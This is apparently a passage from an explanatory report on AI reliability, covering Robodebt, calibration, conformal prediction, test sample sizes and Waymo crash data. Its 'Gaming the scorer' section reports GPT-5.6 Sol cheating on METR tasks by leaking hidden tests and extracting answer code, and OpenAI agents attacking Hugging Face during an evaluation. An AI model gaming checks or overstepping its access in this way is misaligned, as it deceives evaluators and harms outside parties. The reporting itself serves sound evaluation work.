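Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage using simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. When people did not supply payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

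Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that basis she was entitled to only

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75 a fortnight

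and the system demands 13 × A$425 = A$5,525 that she does not owe. Her tax record is accurate and the division is correct. Averaging would do no harm to someone with a steady wage, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year are very likely to have uneven incomes. The proxy was at its worst for the people the scheme was aimed at.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis, and the next year it promised to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Officials could have found the problem at the start by collecting payslips from a few hundred people and comparing their real fortnightly incomes with the averages. The same kind of check works for other proxies if it includes the people for whom the proxy is most likely to fail.

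### Gaming the scorer

When developers train an agent by rewarding answers that pass a check, they use the check as a proxy for good work. Training reinforces any behaviour that passes, including ways of passing without doing the task. The agent may then behave the same way in tests and in real use.

METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The estimate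 depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, counting the attempts as failures makes the most sense, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is of no use to her.

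METR adds that a task's wording and the software around the model can affect how often it cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The behaviour can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, as Forlini mentions, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

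There is reason to suspect gaming when an agent unexpectedly succeeds at a very hard task, or when its solution passes the known tests but fails new ones. The most direct evidence is the record of what the agent did, which may show, for example, that it opened files it had no reason to read. A clean record does not rule out gaming. METR warns that if later models appear to game less, they may only have become better at avoiding detection.

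### How these errors differ from human ones

People also bluff in exams, agree with their superiors and pursue a target instead of its purpose. Some AI errors are ones a person could easily make. TRT Haber reports that on 4 August Gemini calculated how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals, but did not subtract the arrivals on 1 August.

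AI systems also make errors that nobody would expect from a person. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time. The model processes text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. An employer can assume that a lawyer who drafts good contracts can count letters, but a model's success at a hard task is weaker evidence that it will manage an easy one.

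Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined this more systematically in several families of older models, in a study published in *Nature* in September 2024. Library Learning Space reports that the larger and more refined models were more accurate but declined fewer questions, so a greater share of their failures were wrong answers. The researchers also compared the errors with people's ratings of difficulty. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found hard, but even on the easiest questions, users could not count on getting a correct answer or on spotting a wrong one.

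Experience helps users to anticipate errors, but it goes out of date quickly. Someone who learned in 2024 that chatbots can't count letters would now be wrong about most new models. Of the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested, 22 had largely disappeared, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Their analysis is a blog post without peer review, and they chose widely cited findings, which developers may have given more attention than obscure ones. A program's errors are still easier to foresee than a person's in one respect, because a hospital can test a program on ten thousand old cases before using it, and no doctor would agree to such a test.

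The largest difference may be how widely one flaw spreads. A second doctor in the same hospital may notice what the first one missed because their blind spots differ, but copies of the same program share the same flaws. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on one model tend to fail together. Even models from different companies can produce correlated errors, as Churilov's 104 shared package names show. Robodebt made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, whereas officials estimating incomes by hand would have erred in different cases and in both directions.

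A flaw that a program repeats is also easier to find and correct. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker of the health program to make it predict a combination of illness and cost instead of cost alone, and their measure of racial bias fell by 84%. This took one change to one program, whereas changing the habits of thousands of doctors would take years.

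## Can the system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A user who knows that a program gets 10% of its answers wrong still doesn't know which ones. If the program attaches a confidence score to each answer, she can check the doubtful answers and act on the rest, provided the scores are informative. They can be informative in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a program is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

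### Calibration without discrimination

In this invented example, three programs answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. They differ only in the confidence they report.

| | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy questions, all answered correctly | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Two hard questions, answered correctly | 70% | 40% | 99% |
| Three hard questions, answered wrongly | 70% | 40% | 95% |
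| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

To find the calibration error, a tester groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The usual measure of discrimination, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The Brier score rewards both qualities, and lower is better:

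Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Program X is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting answers, because it gives them all the same score. Program Z is badly overconfident, but a user who checks every answer scored below 97% will catch all three errors. A tester with enough marked answers can also correct program Z's overconfidence by replacing each score with the share of answers at that score that were right. Rescaling can't make program X useful for sorting, because its answers would still all have the same score.

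The Brier score is lowest, on average, when a program reports its true chance of being right. The score also depends on accuracy. A program that is right with probability *p* and reports *p* every time scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for program X. A published Brier score shows discrimination only if it is lower than *p*(1 − *p*) for that program's accuracy.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence score

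The simplest way to estimate whether a language model is likely to be wrong is to ask it for the probability that its answer is correct, or for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 100%. This method can be used with any language model. But Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that the number may reflect a style of communication learned in training and have little to do with the chance of being right.

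Someone with access to a model's output probabilities can use those instead. A language model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token it might add next. The geometric mean of these probabilities gives a score that doesn't favour short answers:

token confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) to the power 1/*n*

These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. They also measure how likely a particular wording is, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. That may be why, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), they match accuracy well on multiple-choice questions but much less well on free-form answers.

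The remaining way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. If 18 of 20 answers are "Paris", the confidence is 90%. For longer answers, another program first groups those that mean the same thing. Generating twenty answers takes about twenty times as much computation as generating one, and the method can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

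### How the three compare

Studies disagree about which method is best, partly because small choices in measurement can change the result. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of answers from five small open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, and varied only the text before each answer. Token confidence averaged 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Its discrimination between right and wrong answers rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The models' stated confidence scored 0.70, so the preceding text determined which method did better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to specify which kind of confidence they tested, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on another.

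*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers, by having GPT-5-mini answer each of almost 1,900 questions 20 times. The average stated confidence, after rescaling on cases already marked right or wrong, had the best Brier score. But on the deception-detection task, every kind of confidence had a discrimination of about 0.5, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals, on four models including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. No method was always best, but those that combined several signals, such as stated confidence and agreement, did well under most conditions.

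Stated confidence also varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

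One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If both had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer therefore gained more from varying their confidence from question to question. However, one person is a tiny sample, and the test made it fairly easy to tell which answers were likely to be wrong, because a quarter of its questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

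### Confidence in agents

In tests on GAIA and τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their own confidence, which the researchers considered the only method available to most users of leading models. The recent gains in calibration were clearest in Anthropic's Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, all the agents were still overconfident.

Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues also checked how accuracy changed when they kept only the answers with the highest confidence. On GAIA, accuracy rose modestly for most models. On τ-bench, this method worked no better than discarding answers at random for most models, and somewhat better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Discrimination on τ-bench thus seems to have improved from a very low level.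 That test has only 26 sound tasks, so a handful of failures can change the result.

Warnings during a task would be more useful than a rating afterwards. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

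Even well-calibrated confidence at each step would not be enough to calculate the chance that the whole task succeeds, because that also depends on how often errors occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right in 95% of runs. If all its errors occur in the same runs, 95% of runs are error-free. If the errors are independent, about 60% of runs are error-free, and if no run contains more than one error, only 50% are.

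### Sending doubtful cases to people

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. An organisation passes the 300 cases where the system is least confident to people, who are wrong 10% of the time.

| | System's errors among the other 700 | People's errors among the 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence sorts well | 21 | 30 | 51 |
| Confidence does not sort at all | 70 | 30 | 100 |

When confidence separates the system's errors from its correct answers well, the 300 cases people review contain 79 of the system's 100 errors, and review replaces those 79 with 30 human errors. When confidence doesn't separate them at all, the 300 cases are like a random sample. They contain 30 of the system's errors, people make 30 others, and the organisation has paid for 300 reviews without reducing the number of errors. This can happen even if the system is perfectly calibrated, because a system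 that is right 90% of the time is calibrated if it reports 90% confidence in every case.

Calibration matters more if the organisation uses a fixed threshold, such as sending every case with confidence below 80% to a person. Program Z never reports less than 95%, so it would send no cases.

The example also assumes that people err on 10% of the cases they receive, but the cases that are hard for the system may be hard for them too. If people get more than about 26% of the 300 wrong, total errors exceed 100 even if the system sorts the cases well. Xu and colleagues found this problem when they passed GPT-5-mini's doubtful answers to raters recruited online. On questions chosen because the model had low confidence in its answers, it got 37.7% right, while raters working without help got 28.4%. Across the full test, passing cases to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more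 right answers in 952. The study was too small to distinguish such a gain from chance, and specialists might have done better than the lay raters.

### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to someone else. Plain accuracy gives no credit for this. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that pays 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

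*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*), and adding *pt* to both sides leaves *p* > *t*.

A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75, and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for *t* = 0.75, which appears to be an error.) At *t* = 0.75, an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.6, so the model should abstain. If the answer is 80% likely to be right, the expected score is 0.2 and the model should answer.

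The threshold can change which model scores best. Suppose a bold model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, while a cautious one answers 60 correctly and 5 wrongly, and both abstain on the rest. The bold model scores higher at *t* = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, but the cautious one scores higher once *t* passes one-third. At *t* = 0.9, the bold model would score −155 points and the cautious one 15, although either might abstain more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

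Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule, so that developers no longer lose points for building models that abstain. Several Indian entrance exams already penalise wrong answers. A tester could run the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model abstains more as the penalty rises. But the rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and it rewards a model for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong without giving it the ability to tell when that is. Program X, for example, would answer every question when *t* is below 0.7 and none when *t* is above 0.7.

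### What further training does to calibration

Pre-training encourages accurate probabilities, because it scores a model on the probability it gave to the text that came next. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's outputs, can undo this. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model gets the same reward whether it reports 51% or 99% confidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that reinforcement learning and further training on examples can both worsen uncertainty estimates. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the confidence stated by models trained with reinforcement learning was inaccurate, and usually less accurate than their token probabilities.

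Developers can include confidence in the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

When a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, *p*, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises as its answers become more accurate. A model therefore gains nothing by stating 0% confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong, which avoids the penalty but brings a reward of 0.

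Training on examples chosen to improve calibration can also help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such training cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of questions and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. These figures use the model's stated confidence, averaged over several attempts that reached the same answer. After training, the calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still about as large as the error on familiar ones had been before training.

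Rabanser and colleagues take the better calibration of recent models as a sign that companies now train for it. Such training could also explain why discrimination on GAIA has not improved as much. An overconfident model can become better calibrated by lowering all its confidence scores, but this doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a program's confidence scores into a list of possible answers. It guarantees how often the list will contain the right one, even if the scores are badly calibrated. For example, a hospital could use it to turn a program's probabilities for possible diagnoses into lists that include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time.

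1. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose correct diagnoses it knows and whose records the developers did not use to build the program.
2. For each patient, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis with an error score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis the program considers at least 15% likely.

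If the program gives flu 80% and nothing else reaches 15%, the list contains only flu. If it gives flu 40%, pneumonia 35% and a blood clot 18%, the list contains all three.

The guarantee depends on the new patient coming from the same mix of cases as the 99 past patients. If she does, the error score of her correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the correct diagnosis on her list. With *n* past patients and a target of 90%, the hospital uses the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. A poor program still meets the target, but its lists may be too long to be useful.

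The 90% is an average over patients and over possible choices of the 99 past cases. With so few past cases, the hospital's actual rate could easily be 87% or 93%. The rate can also differ between groups. If the lists are right for 94% of 900 adults but only 54% of 100 children, the overall rate is still 90%. The hospital can repeat the procedure for children alone, if it has enough past cases involving children.

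Lists with a single diagnosis need extra care, because a hospital may be tempted to act on them without a doctor's review. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 90 of them, and the other 400 get longer lists that always include the correct diagnosis. The lists include the correct diagnosis for 91% of all patients, so the guarantee holds, but 15% of the single diagnoses are wrong.

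The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, because it assumes that new patients resemble the old ones. A hospital that set its threshold in 2019 could not have relied on the guarantee in spring 2020, when covid-19 patients began to arrive. It would have needed to reset the threshold using a new set of patients with known diagnoses. For agents, the assumption can fail within a single task because each step depends on the ones before it. Lin and colleagues point out that many established methods for estimating uncertainty assume independent cases.

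## How many cases must be tested to support a reliability claim?

Suppose a hospital wants to claim that a program sends fewer than 1 in 100 urgent referral letters to the routine queue. It tests the program on 300 urgent letters, and the program gets them all right. This is strong evidence against a high failure rate, because a program that failed often would probably have made a mistake in 300 letters, but it doesn't prove that the program never fails.

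### The rule of three

If a program fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

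*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system makes no failures in 300 test cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%. Only cases in which the failure could have happened count. For example, if a hospital is testing whether a system misses urgent letters, and 5% of letters are urgent, it has to collect about 6,000 letters to find 300 urgent ones.

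The 95% confidence level means that a tester who applies this method to many programs that fail 1% of the time will wrongly pass about 5% of them. The 95% is not the probability that this particular program fails on fewer than 1% of cases, which also depends on what the tester knew before testing.

If the program makes two mistakes in the 300 cases, the tester looks for the failure rate at which two or fewer mistakes would be 5% likely. For rare failures, the Poisson distribution gives this chance in terms of the expected number of mistakes, λ = *np*:

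e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 6.3

The bound is then 6.3 ÷ 300, or about 2.1%, although the program failed on only 0.67% of the letters.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 300 cases | Cases needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 470 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 770 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,050 |

A small test that allows no failures also rejects many good programs. A program that fails on 0.5% of cases, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a 300-case test. If the hospital tests 1,050 cases and allows up to five failures, the program's chance of passing rises to 57%.

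The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance. Someone who plans 300, sees one failure and carries on to 470 gives the program a second chance to pass. A program with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

### Error bars on an accuracy score

When a program makes a fair number of mistakes, testers usually report its accuracy with a standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between tests of the same size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for an accuracy *s* on *n* independent questions:

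standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score. A model that gets 92% of 500 questions right has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so its interval runs from about 89.6% to 94.4%. The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, because it gives an interval of zero width, so the rule of three is used instead.

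Two models that scored 92% and 90% on 500 questions each may be equally good. Miller advises giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5, the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) falls by about half, without any extra questions.

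Few testers follow this advice. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, reports that most language model evaluations are still published without error bars. When the same model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### What breaks the calculation

Both the rule of three and the standard error assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. If a tester rewords each of 30 letters in ten ways, she has 300 cases but perhaps only 30 separate chances to find a flaw.

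Miller measured how much related questions increase the standard error of scores for Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while correcting for the shared passages gave 1.34, about three times as much. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correction made the standard error 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added 10%, so a tester can't guess the size of the correction from the test's design.

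The correction uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how strongly results on related questions agree, so it doesn't help when the program makes no mistakes. The cautious choice is then to count only the 30 original letters as test cases, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 10% instead of 1%.

Running the same case again has limited value for similar reasons. In an example from Miller, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

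Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

Records from real use have the same problem, because failures tend to come in clusters. Pan and colleagues found this in the Californian records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode. For Waymo's cars, the rate per mile fell by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. When Pan and colleagues allowed for this extra variation, they could not distinguish the fall from chance, although it was weak evidence of improvement when they treated the events as independent.

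The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those the program will meet in use. Suppose the hospital tests only typed letters, but a tenth of its real letters are handwritten and the program misroutes 15% of those. Even if the program routed every typed letter correctly, it would misroute 1.5% of all letters. Testing more typed letters would not reveal these errors, and would make the hospital more confident in an estimated error rate that is too low.

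A reliability claim also depends on how many of the failures the marker, human or AI, catches. If the marker catches only half, 300 cases with no detected failures support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%, not 1%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a method by Feng and colleagues (2026) that accounts for an AI marker's errors in such claims.

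Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose a program fails on two of 300 letters, and the developer repairs both faults and runs the test again. The program now passes on all 300, but this doesn't count as passing 300 new cases, because the developer used these letters to guide the repair. The repaired program needs to be tested on new letters, and so may a program whose model or prompt changes later.

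### Failures too rare to test for

Halving the claimed failure rate doubles the number of error-free cases needed to support it. To show that a payment agent sends money to the wrong account less than once in ten million transfers, a bank would need 30 million transfers without that error, which is more than it could realistically run as a trial.

Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand machines running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish such rates for software. Bev Littlewood and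 Lorenzo Strigini argued much the same that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An engineer who considers every failure rate equally plausible at the start, then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

A tester can need fewer cases if she starts with other evidence, such as the record of a very similar system. Suppose a program may contain a flaw that makes it fail on 1% of cases. If she has no idea whether the flaw is there, she puts the chance at 50%, and 100 clean cases lower it to 27%. If earlier evidence had already reduced the chance to 10%, the same 100 cases would lower it to 4%. Getting from 50% to 4% by testing alone would take about 320 cases, so the earlier evidence saves her about 220 tests.

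This works much less well for very rare failures. If the flaw causes one failure in a million cases, 100 clean cases barely change the 10% chance of a flaw. Nearly all her confidence then comes from what she believed before the test, so she needs good grounds for that belief.

Some of those grounds can come from the design. If the bank's own software refuses every transfer above $1,000, the agent cannot mistakenly send $1 million in one transfer. The bank then only has to show that the refusal works, which is much simpler than establishing how the agent behaves.

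Adding a second safeguard supports a reliability claim less than it seems to. Suppose one program misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, and another that checks its work also misses 1 in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same prescription one time in a million. A hospital could support each program's rate by testing it on 3,000 dangerous prescriptions without a miss, but it would need three million to confirm the combined rate directly. With fewer, it is relying on the assumption that the misses are independent. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written programs in parallel. The objection is stronger for agents built on the same model, because they tend to fail together, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates in that situation.

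Stress tests target the conditions where failures are most likely. Pan and colleagues describe tests that feed a system corrupted or hostile inputs, or make its tools fail. If a program could only go wrong on handwritten letters, and these make up 1% of the total, then 300 handwritten letters processed without error would put the overall failure rate below 0.01%. Showing the same with the usual mix of letters would take 30,000. The smaller sample is enough only if engineers know that failures occur nowhere else and how common the difficult cases are. Otherwise, a stress test can still reveal faults to repair, but it can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

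### How far must a self-driving car drive?

American road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so that is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher:

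3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the RAND report, gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock's paper mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the underlying argument more than twenty years earlier.

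A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, with only a 5% chance of having none. If the fleet has one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that cars are somewhat safer than people takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The same paper criticises RAND's model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

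Less serious crashes are more frequent, so a company can measure them sooner. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), it judged that 6.1 million miles with a human operator on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company publishes this comparison:

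| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figures in the top row imply three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. As in the rule-of-three table, three failures are compatible with an expected number of up to about 7.8, which is 13% of 58, so chance can't explain the gap. But the bound accounts only for chance, and more driving would not remove any bias in the human figure.

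Waymo built the human baseline from police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the any-injury row but not in the other two, which may therefore understate how often people crash.

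Other choices favour the cars. The baseline is an average of all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so the cars would have less of an advantage over a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says the mileage data for that comparison are hard to obtain. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty trips can't explain much of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

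Waymo's methods have passed peer review, but its newest figures have not. The latest peer-reviewed figures are in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes in all three categories, including 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

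The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure of 82%. Its crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage because federal rules don't require companies to report it.

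The distance of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's target of 275 million, but that target assumed no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news article, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The crash counts even though the Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, because the human baseline also includes deaths that a driver could not have prevented. Even if this were the only death, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the 2013 average would have at most one death over this distance about 20% of the time.

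The 2013 rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately in the areas where it drives, and it counts them together with serious injuries. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the two need not fall by the same proportion. Waymo also cites its own reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

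The record also combines miles from many versions of the software, because separating them would leave too few miles for each. It is therefore better evidence about Waymo's cars in general than about the latest release. It does not cover driving in snow or on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

### How much worse is acceptable?

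An organisation that wants to replace an existing method may only need to know that the new one is not meaningfully worse. This is called non-inferiority. The organisation first fixes a margin, the largest loss of performance it would accept. The new method passes if the upper bound on its actual loss of performance is below the margin.

Choosing the margin means judging how much extra harm is acceptable. Suppose doctors send 5% of urgent letters to the routine queue by mistake, and a program would sort the letters days faster. With 1,000 urgent letters a year, a margin of two percentage points means accepting up to 20 more delayed patients a year in exchange for faster sorting. If the hospital could not defend that number to patients, it should choose a smaller margin. It should also consider how much better the doctors are than a simple rule. If the rule would misroute 8% of urgent letters,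 the doctors improve on it by three points, and a two-point margin could give up most of that benefit.

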